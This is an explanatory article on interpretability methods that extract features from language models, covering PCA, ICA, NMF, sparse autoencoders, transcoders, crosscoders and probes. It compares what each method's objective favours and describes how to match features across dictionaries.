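# Comparing the features that different interpretability methods extract from the same model

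## What it means to extract features from a trained model

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants are set by training. Its builders choose the training procedure and the data, but not what the network ends up computing, and they get a large file of numbers with no explanation of what they mean. Interpretability research tries to work out what such a network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs, and much of this work begins with feature extraction. Researchers record the numbers that pass through a network while it runs and break them into parts that a person can describe one at a time, such as "this text is French" or "a bracket is still open".

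Several methods extract features from a trained model. Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are general statistical techniques. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that reconstructs the model's activity from a few entries in a long list of candidate features. A transcoder is similar but predicts a component's output from its input. Each method produces its own list of features, which researchers call a dictionary. These dictionaries differ even for the same model, so it is unclear whether a given feature belongs to the model or to the method that produced it.

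### One sentence passing through a language model

A test case in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a competent model completes with "Bob".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, the two small models that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied, and can have tens of thousands in large models. At this point, the vector for the final "to" holds little more than the identity of the word. To predict "Bob", the model has to bring information about the people in the story to that position.

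It does so in layers. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of layers with two main components each. The attention component moves information between positions, and so can carry something about "Bob" forward to "to". The other component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on every position separately: it expands the vector into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of that list, and compresses the result back to the original length. Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, apart from some rescaling, the effect of one layer is

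new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output,

where the MLP takes as its input the vector to which attention has already added its part. The running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, every layer reads from it and adds to it, and at any depth it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer the model converts the vector at "to" into a score for every possible next token, and "Bob" should come out on top.

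An activation is the vector that the network holds at one layer while it processes one token, or one image patch in an image model. The Alice sentence gives only about fifteen activations per layer, far too few to analyse, so researchers run much more text through the model and store the activations at the chosen layer. Cunningham and colleagues collected about seven million activations for one of their experiments on Pythia-410M. Feature extraction starts from the resulting table, which has one row per token and one column per entry of the vector.

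### Why single neurons are hard to read

Whether it makes sense to read such a table column by column depends on where in the network the activations come from. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each entry of the expanded list separately, which is some reason to expect individual entries, called neurons, to have their own meanings. Individual entries in the residual stream have no special significance, because one could rotate every vector in it, adjust all the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model with exactly the same outputs in which every individual number had changed.

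Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that clearly detect curves, but reports that such clean cases seem rare in large language models. Columns of the residual stream have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues looked for the column in their model that best represented apostrophes, and found that it carried different information at different levels of activation. Their SAE, trained on the same activations, produced a feature that responded to apostrophes and almost nothing else.

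A newer finding somewhat weakens the case against neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports on pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In most configurations, more than half of the features that appeared in both transcoders of a pair were neurons of the original model.

### Features as directions

The alternative to reading columns is to treat the activation as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries, and a feature as a direction in that space. The model's activation x is then approximately a weighted sum,

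x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is a fixed direction and each a is the strength of that feature on the token at hand. A neuron is the special case of a direction that runs along one axis. The best-known evidence for this picture comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if the space contained a direction for gender. To compare two directions, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites.

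The leading explanation for why a network would use directions that don't line up with individual neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If most features are absent most of the time, they can share the space with little interference. Space is scarce in the residual stream. Halfway through a typical fifty-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

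Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to compress five features into a vector of two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active all the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

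The pentagon shows how superposition causes interference and produces polysemantic units. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, a measurement along either neighbouring direction therefore gives 0.31, even though that neighbour is absent. A nonlinear step with a suitable threshold can remove this interference as long as few features are active at once. If the pentagon is turned so that one corner lies on the first axis, the first of the two numbers is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the five features. That number goes up for three features and down for two, so it has no single meaning when inspected alone.

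All this remains a hypothesis for large models. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, so their existence does not prove superposition. Some concepts also occupy curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces rather than one straight line. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

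### Extracted features and true features

If features do overlap in this way, nobody can observe them directly, so a method has to infer them. Cunningham and colleagues suppose that every activation is a sum of a few unknown directions, the "ground truth network features", and they train an SAE in the hope that each unknown direction will have a close counterpart in its dictionary. The directions in the trained dictionary are the extracted features. The unknown directions are the true features, the properties that the model itself represents and uses. Training scores the dictionary on how well it rebuilds activations from few entries, so a dictionary can score well even if its directions don't match the true features.

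It is hard to say what would make a feature true. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions. If any function of the input counts, an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car" is as good a feature as either alone. Counting only properties that humans understand would exclude any unfamiliar regularity that a protein-folding network may have discovered. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues instead require a feature's activation to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour associated with it. The causal requirement is harder to meet, because a direction can track a concept without the model using it.

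The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* uses a thought experiment to illustrate how the two can differ. A language model is trained on text that contains no Wikipedia, and an SAE is then trained on that model's activations over text that does include Wikipedia. The SAE will probably learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation syntax, because such a feature helps compress the activations, but the model never saw that syntax in training and is very unlikely to have a dedicated direction for it. The post also proposes a test in which five real SAE features are mixed with five invented ones of similar character, to see whether anyone can pick out the real ones using the model alone, without the dataset.

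The true features are known only in constructed cases. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) defines a dictionary of features and generates artificial activations by adding up the directions of about sixty features at a time, each scaled by a random strength. Any method's output can then be compared with the original dictionary. Real language models have no such list, so the evidence about their features has to be indirect.

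### What disagreement and agreement could mean

If two methods process the same activations and one returns a feature that the other lacks, one of the methods may be wrong. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studied a model with known internal features. An SAE reconstructed the activations with little error, but its directions had an average cosine of only 0.47 with the true ones. A transcoder on the same model reached 0.71. In this case, the two methods disagreed because the SAE's features were further from the true ones, though the transcoder's were also imperfect.

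Both methods may also be right when their features differ. If a model represents some quantity, such as sentence length, along a curve, a dictionary of straight directions can only approximate the curve in short pieces, and there are many equally good ways to divide it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives evidence of this. Different types of SAE produced directions that matched poorly one by one, which would suggest a conflict, but the same SAEs agreed strongly when the researchers restricted the comparison to activations from particular curved structures.

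Alternatively, the two dictionaries may capture different concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE design assumes concepts are arranged in a certain way in activation space, so it finds concepts arranged that way and may miss others entirely. This should be even more true of methods as different as ICA and SAEs. *ICA Lens* (2026) matched ICA and SAE features from the same model and layer and found partial overlap. When an ICA feature had no close SAE match, the nearest SAE feature usually didn't activate on the token that activated the ICA feature most. This could mean that the two methods capture different concepts, or that the ICA feature corresponds to nothing the model uses.

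We can test these explanations by removing features and observing how the model's behaviour changes. If two dictionaries describe the same structure, removing it using either one should change the behaviour in much the same way. If each dictionary covers something the other lacks, each should contain features whose removal does damage that the other dictionary can't explain. Removing an artefact of the method should have no distinct effect, although removing a direction that mixes several real features will have some effect. A single pair of dictionaries may well contain examples of every kind, so each feature has to be judged separately.

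Agreement between methods needs the same suspicion, because the methods can share a bias. PCA, ICA, SAEs and transcoders all look for directions, so if a model stores something in another form, they will all force it into directions. They also share their data. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) applied an SAE and PCA to the same embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) of social media posts. Seventy-six features matched one to one, and only 10 SAE features and 8 PCA features had no counterpart at all; the rest corresponded as splits or mergers. The study attributes the match to stable structure in the dataset. That suits its purpose, which was to learn about the posts, but such agreement is weaker evidence about the model, since a pattern prominent enough in the text could appear in every dictionary whether or not the model relies on it. The Wikipedia feature in the thought experiment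 might easily pass a test of agreement.

Researchers disagree about how much to expect a dictionary to reveal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 percent of the features in one large SAE recurred when they changed the random starting weights. They regard SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not as the list of what the model truly uses. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the opposite hope, that a unique set of basic features exists and that larger SAEs recover more and more of it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that suitable design and training can produce dictionaries that largely agree from run to run, and that researchers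 should routinely report this consistency. They grant that a highly consistent dictionary may still misrepresent the model.

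## How each method extracts features and what it rewards

Each extraction method takes a table of activations, each a vector with d entries. It returns a list of directions and a rule for calculating how strongly each direction is present on a given token. Many different lists can rebuild the same activations as weighted sums, so a method needs a further criterion, called its objective, to choose among them. We can use the objective to predict which features the method will favour before anyone applies it to a real model.

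To make the predictions exact, suppose that all activations lie in a plane and that the model represents two features there, along the directions f₁ = (0.87, 0.5) and f₂ = (0.87, −0.5). Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. Each feature is active on 5 percent of tokens, always at strength 1 and independently of the other. The activation is then zero on about 90 percent of tokens, f₁ alone on 4.75 percent, f₂ alone on another 4.75 percent, and their sum, (1.73, 0), on the remaining 0.25 percent.

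### Principal component analysis

PCA subtracts the average activation from every row and finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the rows vary most:

maximise Var(v · x).

Each component after the first is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier components. A space with d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, so PCA can't return more than d features. A component's score on a token is v · x.

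In the plane, the variance is 1.5 units along the horizontal axis and 0.5 along the vertical one, where a unit is the variance of one feature's strength. The first component is therefore (1, 0), which bisects the angle between the two features and has a cosine of 0.87 with both. The second is (0, 1), with cosines of 0.5 and −0.5. Neither component is a feature of the model, since the first mostly indicates that one of the features is active and the second indicates which one.

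PCA should therefore favour directions along which many activations vary widely, whether or not those directions blend several features. Rare features are at a disadvantage because a feature as strong as f₁ but active on only one token in a thousand contributes about a fiftieth as much variance.

PCA is also a compression method. If an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it) contains only linear steps, the PCA solution minimizes its reconstruction error. *Position* (2025) is one of several works that restate this classical result.

 

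Dropping PCA's restrictions can greatly reduce reconstruction error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares PCA with TopK SAEs on nine language models, allowing PCA 64 coefficients per token apart from the first component. On GPT-2, a fixed set of 64 components left 54 percent of the variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 separately for each token reduced this to 36 percent, and the SAE left 14 percent. The SAE had the lowest error on all nine models. Lower error is stronger evidence that the SAE compresses activations well than that its features are correct.

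### Independent component analysis

ICA models the activation as a mixture of statistically independent sources and tries to separate them. A sum of independent quantities usually looks more like a bell curve than the individual quantities do, so ICA treats a direction whose scores look very unlike a bell curve as a good candidate for a single source.

*ICA Lens* uses an algorithm called FastICA. After subtracting the average, it whitens the data: it expresses each activation in terms of the principal components and divides every component by its standard deviation. All directions now have the same variance, so variance can no longer distinguish between them. The algorithm then searches for the rotation W that makes the scores

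s = W · (whitened activation)

as far from a bell curve as possible, as measured by the average of log cosh(s), a smooth function that grows more slowly than a square.

In the plane, whitening shrinks the horizontal axis relative to the vertical one and turns f₁ and f₂ into (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). They are now at right angles, and only the rotation remains to be found. Excess kurtosis, another common measure of distance from a bell curve, shows how the search can find it. It is 0 for a bell curve and large for a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally not. For either feature here it is about 15. At an angle φ from f₁ in the whitened plane it is

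15 × (cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ),

which falls to 7.5 halfway between the features, exactly where PCA's components lie. The maximum is at the features themselves, so ICA can recover both, up to sign and length, once it undoes the whitening.

ICA gives two vectors per component. The writing direction is what the feature adds to the activation, here f₁. The reading direction measures the feature's strength without interference from f₂, so it must be perpendicular to f₂. It is therefore (0.5, 0.87), 30 degrees from f₁. Mistakenly comparing a writing direction with a reading direction would give a cosine of 0.87, even though both vectors describe the same feature perfectly.

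The objective should favour rare features with sharp peaks. For a feature that is either on or off, excess kurtosis is roughly one divided by the share of tokens on which it is on. *ICA Lens* reports that in three language models, components with higher kurtosis tended to need less preceding text to activate, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. This gives some reason to expect many of these features to be local.

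Conventional ICA returns at most d components, and sometimes fewer in practice. *ICA Lens* first scales every activation to length 1, because a few very long activations disrupt the fitting, and it accepts a layer if at least 95 percent of the components converge. Otherwise, it halves the number of components and fits again. The number of ICA features in a layer can therefore depend on how hard the layer was to fit.

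### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids subtraction. It approximates a table of activations H as a product,

H ≈ Z Sᵀ, with every entry of Z and S at least zero,

where the columns of S are the directions and Z holds their strengths. Parts can only add up, as a nose and a mouth add up to a face, so the objective should favour components that contribute something and never cancel each other. The researcher chooses the number of parts, usually no more than d. Unlike with PCA and ICA, the algebra doesn't impose this limit.

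NMF's non-negativity constraint applies to each column of the table, so it is a natural choice for neurons whose outputs are never negative. It is an odd choice for the residual stream, whose entries take both signs and whose axes have no special meaning. Rotating the space would change which directions count as non-negative. In *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models*, Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues (2026) applied PCA, ICA and NMF to models of wearable-sensor data. NMF generally did worst when they used the components to transfer health predictions from one model to another, and they suspect this is because non-negativity fits centred data poorly.

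Even on suitable data, NMF's non-negativity constraint may not narrow down the solutions much. If no activation has a negative entry and the number of parts equals d, the original columns are already a perfect solution. Agreement between NMF features and neurons could therefore come from the method alone.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE calculates the strengths z of its m features from the activation x, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

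z = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = D z + c.

The columns of D are the directions in the dictionary. The first step, the encoder, multiplies by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function σ that sets most strengths to zero. Training adjusts both steps to minimise a loss, in the original design

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the total feature strength multiplied by λ, a coefficient that the researcher sets. SAEs usually keep the columns of D at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate.

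Sparse coding is older than the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and has the same goal, but its conventional algorithms search for the best feature strengths separately for every input. Barez and colleagues explain that this is too slow for modern language models. The SAE's encoder replaces the search with a single calculation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a less practical argument for the encoder to earlier work on SAEs, which is that if only a long search can read out a feature, the model itself may not be able to read it either. That work did not test the argument.

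The number of directions in a dictionary, m, can be larger than the number of dimensions. Such a dictionary is called overcomplete, and SAEs are nearly always overcomplete. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4, and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were ever active. Researchers chose these sizes, so they don't measure how many features the model has.

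In the plane, f₁ and f₂ rebuild every activation exactly, and so do PCA's two directions, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. For a token with f₁ alone, the penalty is 1 with the true dictionary and 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37 with PCA's directions (which need an added copy of the vertical one pointing down, because strengths can't be negative). The average penalty over all tokens is 0.100 with the true features and 0.134 with PCA's directions, so minimizing it selects the true features.

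A spare dictionary entry weakens this result. When both features are active, the true dictionary incurs a penalty of 2, but a third entry along the bisector could rebuild the sum alone for a penalty of 1.73. The penalty therefore slightly favors adding a feature for "both", and does so more strongly if the two occur together more often. That extra direction is also PCA's first component, so PCA and the SAE would both return it even though the model has no such feature.

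*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, any unsupervised reconstruction objective with no additional assumptions contains no information that could separate them.

Another preference follows from the reconstruction term. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that when features are sparse enough, the reconstruction loss is approximately a sum of separate errors, one for each true feature, each multiplied by

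(probability that the feature is active alone) × (its average squared strength).

A feature that is active alone on 1 percent of tokens at strength 2 weighs as much as one that is active alone on 4 percent at strength 1. If the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, frequent and strong features should enter first. The result assumes that the model stores features as directions, and it also applies to transcoders and crosscoders.

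### How the SAE variants differ

The variants differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features small. For example, an encoder with a dictionary of four features might give the values 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 on the first token and 2, 0.3, 0.1 and −1 on the second, before the nonlinear step.

**ReLU with an L1 penalty** keeps every positive value, which is seven of the eight, and relies on the penalty to push small values to zero during training. The penalty also shrinks large values. If one feature of true strength a is active, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates strengths by λ/2, and features weaker than that disappear. Shi and colleagues describe the Gated SAE, a variant that reduces this shrinkage by using one path to decide whether a feature is active and another to estimate its strength.

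**TopK** keeps the k largest values on each token and needs no penalty. With k = 2, it keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and discards the 3, and on the second it keeps 2 and 0.3. The researcher controls sparsity directly, but a complicated token gets no more features than a simple one. Large TopK dictionaries can also fill up with dead features, which never activate. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90 percent were dead without countermeasures. They say a better starting point and an extra loss term that trained dead features on the remaining error reduced this to 7 percent in the GPT-4 dictionary. They also warn that TopK solutions come to resemble principal components as k approaches the number of dimensions, so agreement between PCA and a TopK SAE may depend on the choice of k.

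**BatchTopK** applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. For a batch of two tokens with an average of two features per token, it keeps the four largest values overall, which are 5, 4 and 3 on the first token and 2 on the second. Tokens with more structure can have more features, but whether a feature is kept depends on the other tokens in the batch.

**JumpReLU** gives each feature its own learned threshold θ and keeps a value only if it exceeds θ. With every threshold at 1, it makes the same selection as BatchTopK in this example, but its selection for one token doesn't depend on the other. Its penalty counts active features regardless of their values, so it doesn't directly push those values down. Because the count changes in jumps, it has no slope for training to follow, so JumpReLU uses an approximate one.

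**Matryoshka** SAEs keep BatchTopK's selection but change the reconstruction task. For example, the first hundred features must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first thousand and the whole dictionary. This addresses absorption. An ordinary SAE may have a feature for words that begin with S that is silent on "snake", because a narrower "snake" feature already includes that information and the SAE is trained to use few features. In a Matryoshka SAE, the early features can't rely on the later ones. Shi and colleagues report that this lowered a measure of absorption for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 in Gemma-2-2B, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. The same design showed no advantage on board-game models whose features researchers partly know. The nesting should favour a hierarchy of broad and narrow features, but the researcher imposes that hierarchy.

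*Projecting Assumptions* derives further predictions from the shape of the region in which a feature can be active. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so they should have trouble with concepts that no flat boundary separates, such as one that depends on an activation's length. In a TopK SAE, the features compete and the regions depend mostly on angle, which should help with some of those concepts. However, a fixed k suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions, and real concepts may not. Some models appear to store the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, while other concepts need only one.

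### A third feature in the plane

Overcomplete dictionaries have a clear advantage when features outnumber dimensions. If we add a third independent feature to the plane, f₃ = (0, 1), as frequent and as strong as the first two, the lines along the three features are evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart.

The vertical variance rises from 0.5 to 1.5 units, equal to the horizontal, so every direction has the same variance and PCA's choice is arbitrary. Excess kurtosis is also the same in every direction, about 7.5, so ICA can't use it to choose directions. A different measure, such as log cosh, might still vary with direction, but the data are already white, so ICA would have to return two directions at right angles. No two of the three features are at right angles, so ICA can get at most one of them right.

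An SAE with three entries has room for all three. It can calculate each strength as

zᵢ = max(0, 2 fᵢ · x − 1),

where the subtraction removes interference from the neighbours. If only f₁ is active, the three products fᵢ · x are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the strengths come out as exactly 1, 0 and 0. The formula works equally well for the other two features alone, and about 95 percent of the tokens with any active feature have only one.

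A method with room for the features can still give the wrong answer on some tokens. In this arrangement f₂ + f₃ equals f₁, so a token with both f₂ and f₃ active is indistinguishable from one with only f₁ active. A sparse method will choose the explanation that needs one feature.

### Transcoders

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out that the SAE objective depends only on the activations of one layer, not on the computations that produce and use them. The same is true of PCA, ICA and NMF. An SAE can therefore devote much of its dictionary to variation that the model barely uses. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that assigned 593 features to a cluster around one direction of high variance. A version that also accounted for the effect on the model's later activations and output assigned two. Replacing that direction's value with one from another input barely changed the output,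 except at the first token.

A transcoder brings some of the computation into the objective. The usual kind reads the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

z = max(0, W x + b)

T(x) = D z + c

loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, gives this formula. A transcoder differs from an SAE only in what it is trained to predict. Each feature has an encoder vector in the space of MLP inputs, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector in the space of MLP outputs, which determines what it adds. The two vectors need not be similar, so a comparison with an SAE has to specify which one it uses. As before, m is a free choice and is usually much larger than d.

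A transcoder's objective should favour input patterns that affect the MLP's output. If the MLP in the example responded to f₁ and ignored f₂, an SAE on its input would still need both features, but a transcoder would need only f₁. The transcoder should also miss anything that bypasses that MLP through the residual stream.

A transcoder's separate encoder and decoder vectors help with tracing a computation. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is its strength multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Only the strength depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues also multiplied an encoder vector by the model's starting vector for each token. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

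In a small blind test, they inspected 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's inputs in Pythia-410M. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. That fits the idea that an SAE has to record the token's identity even where the MLP makes little use of it, but the evidence is weak because the test covered only one layer and a hundred features.

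It isn't clear whether transcoders or SAEs are more accurate. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the trade-off between sparsity and damage to the model's predictions, and found transcoders at least as good as SAEs in three models. Shi and colleagues cite a conflicting result from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, who found transcoders worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Differences in how carefully each team tuned each method may explain the conflict.

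### Crosscoders

A residual stream carries features forward, so separate SAEs at ten layers may learn the same persistent feature ten times. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers. It calculates a single list of strengths from all the layers together, and each feature has a separate direction in each layer. The loss is a sum over layers l:

Σₗ ‖xˡ − x̂ˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (Σₗ ‖Dᵢˡ‖),

where ‖Dᵢˡ‖ is the length of feature i's direction in layer l. A feature that is absent from a layer has a length near zero there.

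In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues apply the same loss to two models instead of two layers and explain why it favours shared features. If representing a feature in one model reduces the error by g and adds a penalty of s, a feature exclusive to that model improves the loss by g − s, while a feature present in both improves it by 2(g − s). When the dictionary has too few entries for every feature, it therefore tends to include the shared ones, and exclusive ones are included only if they cover a lot of inputs. In the team's comparisons of real models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The same difference appeared in a constructed case with about 700 true features and 1,024 dictionary entries, but vanished in another with 450 true features and 4,096 entries.

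Whether a crosscoder finds "layer-specific" features at all may also depend on the exact form of the penalty. Penalizing the sum of a feature's lengths encourages features to concentrate in one place. A feature with length 1 in one place and 0 in the other has a sum of 1, while one with length 0.71 in both has the same overall length but a sum of 1.41. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that a penalty on the overall length doesn't produce exclusive features.

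A cross-layer transcoder combines the ideas of crosscoders and transcoders. It reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. It should favour features whose effects extend over many layers.

### Directions from labelled examples

The methods described so far return features without names. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore trains a classifier on PCA and SAE features to find which ones carry an attribute such as a city's continent. In supervised methods, researchers first label examples, for instance as French or not French, and then look for the direction that corresponds to the label.

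The simplest method is the difference of means:

v = (average activation with the property) − (average activation without it).

In the plane with two features, the difference between the two averages is exactly f₁ when the label is "the first feature is active". The second feature is independent of the label, so it contributes equally to both averages and cancels out. If f₂ were instead active on half of the tokens with f₁ and on 5 percent of the others, the difference would be f₁ + 0.45 f₂, about 18 degrees away from f₁. The method also misses any property that changes the spread of the activations but not their average.

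A linear probe instead finds the weights w for which w · x + b best predicts the label. When fitted by least squares to the same plane, it returns the reading direction (0.5, 0.87), which is perpendicular to f₂ because measuring along this direction ignores the second feature. The probe's direction is 30 degrees from the difference of means, but both are correct, since difference of means gives the direction in which the feature changes the activation and the probe gives the best direction for detecting the feature.

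Both methods should favour whatever separates the labelled groups in that dataset, including properties that only correlate with the label. Successful prediction of a property is weak evidence that the model uses it because, as Shi and colleagues note, a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights. There is one direction per label, so the number of directions can exceed d, but researchers can find only the features they have already thought of. Each direction normally comes from a single layer.

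### Expected preferences

The predictions come from the objectives alone. Real training can stop at a poor solution, and a model's features may be neither sparse nor independent, so a dictionary from a real model could look quite different. In the table, d is the number of dimensions of the activation.

| Method | Objective | Expected preference | Maximum number of features | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
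| PCA | Greatest variance along perpendicular directions | Strong, widespread variation; blends of features | d | One layer |
| ICA | Scores least like a bell curve, after whitening | Rare, sharply peaked, often local features | d | One layer |
| NMF | Reconstruction by addition only | Parts that never cancel; directions close to single neurons | Chosen by the researcher, usually up to d | One layer |
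| SAE | Reconstruction with few active features | Frequent and strong sparse features; combinations that occur together | Any number | One layer |
| Transcoder | Prediction of a component's output with few active features | Input patterns that affect that component's output | Any number | Input and output of one component |
| Crosscoder | Reconstruction of several layers from one list of strengths | Features that persist across layers | Any number | Several layers |
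| Difference of means | Difference between the averages of labelled groups | The labelled property and whatever accompanies it | One per label | One layer |
| Linear probe | Best linear prediction of a label | The most reliable way to detect the label, used by the model or not | One per label | One layer |

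## How to match and count features across methods and layers

The expected preferences are claims about which features each method returns, so testing them means counting how many features two dictionaries share. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Run both methods on the same model, at the same layer, over the same text.
2. Scale every direction to length 1 and decide what to do about its sign.
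3. Compute a similarity between every feature of one dictionary and every feature of the other.
4. Use the similarities to pair features up.
5. Choose a threshold that a pair must pass to count as a match.
6. Count the matches, and say which features the total includes.

The count can depend heavily on how features are matched. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) compared SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits from different random starting weights. In one configuration, 48 percent of features had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Only 1.7 percent of features in the same dictionaries had a match under a stricter rule, which required the best pairing of encoder vectors to agree with the best pairing of decoder vectors and both cosines to exceed 0.7.

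### What to hold fixed

Both methods have to process the same activations, because a dictionary fitted to news articles would differ from one fitted to computer code even if the same method produced both. ICA works on whitened activations and many SAE recipes rescale them, so researchers have to convert every direction back to the model's own coordinates before comparing them. They should then compare the directions that features write only with other directions that features write. A transcoder's decoder vectors, for example, are most naturally compared with the decoder vectors of an SAE trained on the MLP's outputs.

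Scaling a direction to length 1 doesn't determine its sign. An SAE feature has a definite sign because its strength can't be negative, but a PCA or ICA component doesn't, since v and −v describe it equally well. Researchers can ignore the sign of the cosine, or they can split each component into two features, one for positive scores and one for negative scores, as *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* does. Splitting makes sense if the two ends of a component mean different things, such as questions at one end and complaints at the other, because an SAE would need two features to represent them.

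### Measuring the similarity of two features

**Decoder cosine** is the cosine of the angle between two features' decoder directions. It can be computed from the trained dictionaries without any further text. It doesn't measure when a feature is active, so it can match features that respond to different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, demonstrated this with SAEs trained on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li copied each SAE, keeping every decoder direction but reassigning the encoder vectors, so that each direction in the copy responded to whatever some other feature had detected. The decoder cosine between each feature and its copy was still exactly 1.

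**Correlation of activations** compares the strengths a and b of two features over the same n tokens:

ρ = Σ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / (n sₐ s_b),

where ā and b̄ are the averages and sₐ and s_b the standard deviations. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used this measure to compare different models, whose activations lie in unrelated spaces. The tokens have to line up, so they compared only models that split text in the same way.

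Correlation can't separate two different features that always occur together. It also depends on the text used, and rare features need a lot of text. A feature active on one token in 100,000 provides only ten examples in a million tokens. A PCA component and an SAE feature with identical directions can also have a correlation well below 1, because anything with a small component along that direction contributes to the PCA score, so the score is rarely exactly zero.

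**Overlap of firing sets** takes the set A of tokens on which one feature is active and the set B for the other, and divides the number of tokens in both by the number in either:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Jaccard similarity between the sets of tokens on which two features are active treats a barely active feature like a strongly active one. PCA and ICA scores have no natural "off" value, so researchers have to choose a cutoff for them. Frequent features also overlap more by chance. Two independent features that are each active on 5 percent of tokens have an expected similarity of about 0.03, which rises to about 0.33 if each is active on half of all tokens.

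The measures can give different values for the same pair. In the example of the two features 60 degrees apart, one feature and the PCA component that bisects the angle between them have a decoder cosine of 0.87 and a correlation of 0.71. Their overlap is 0.51 if the component counts as active whenever its score is above average.

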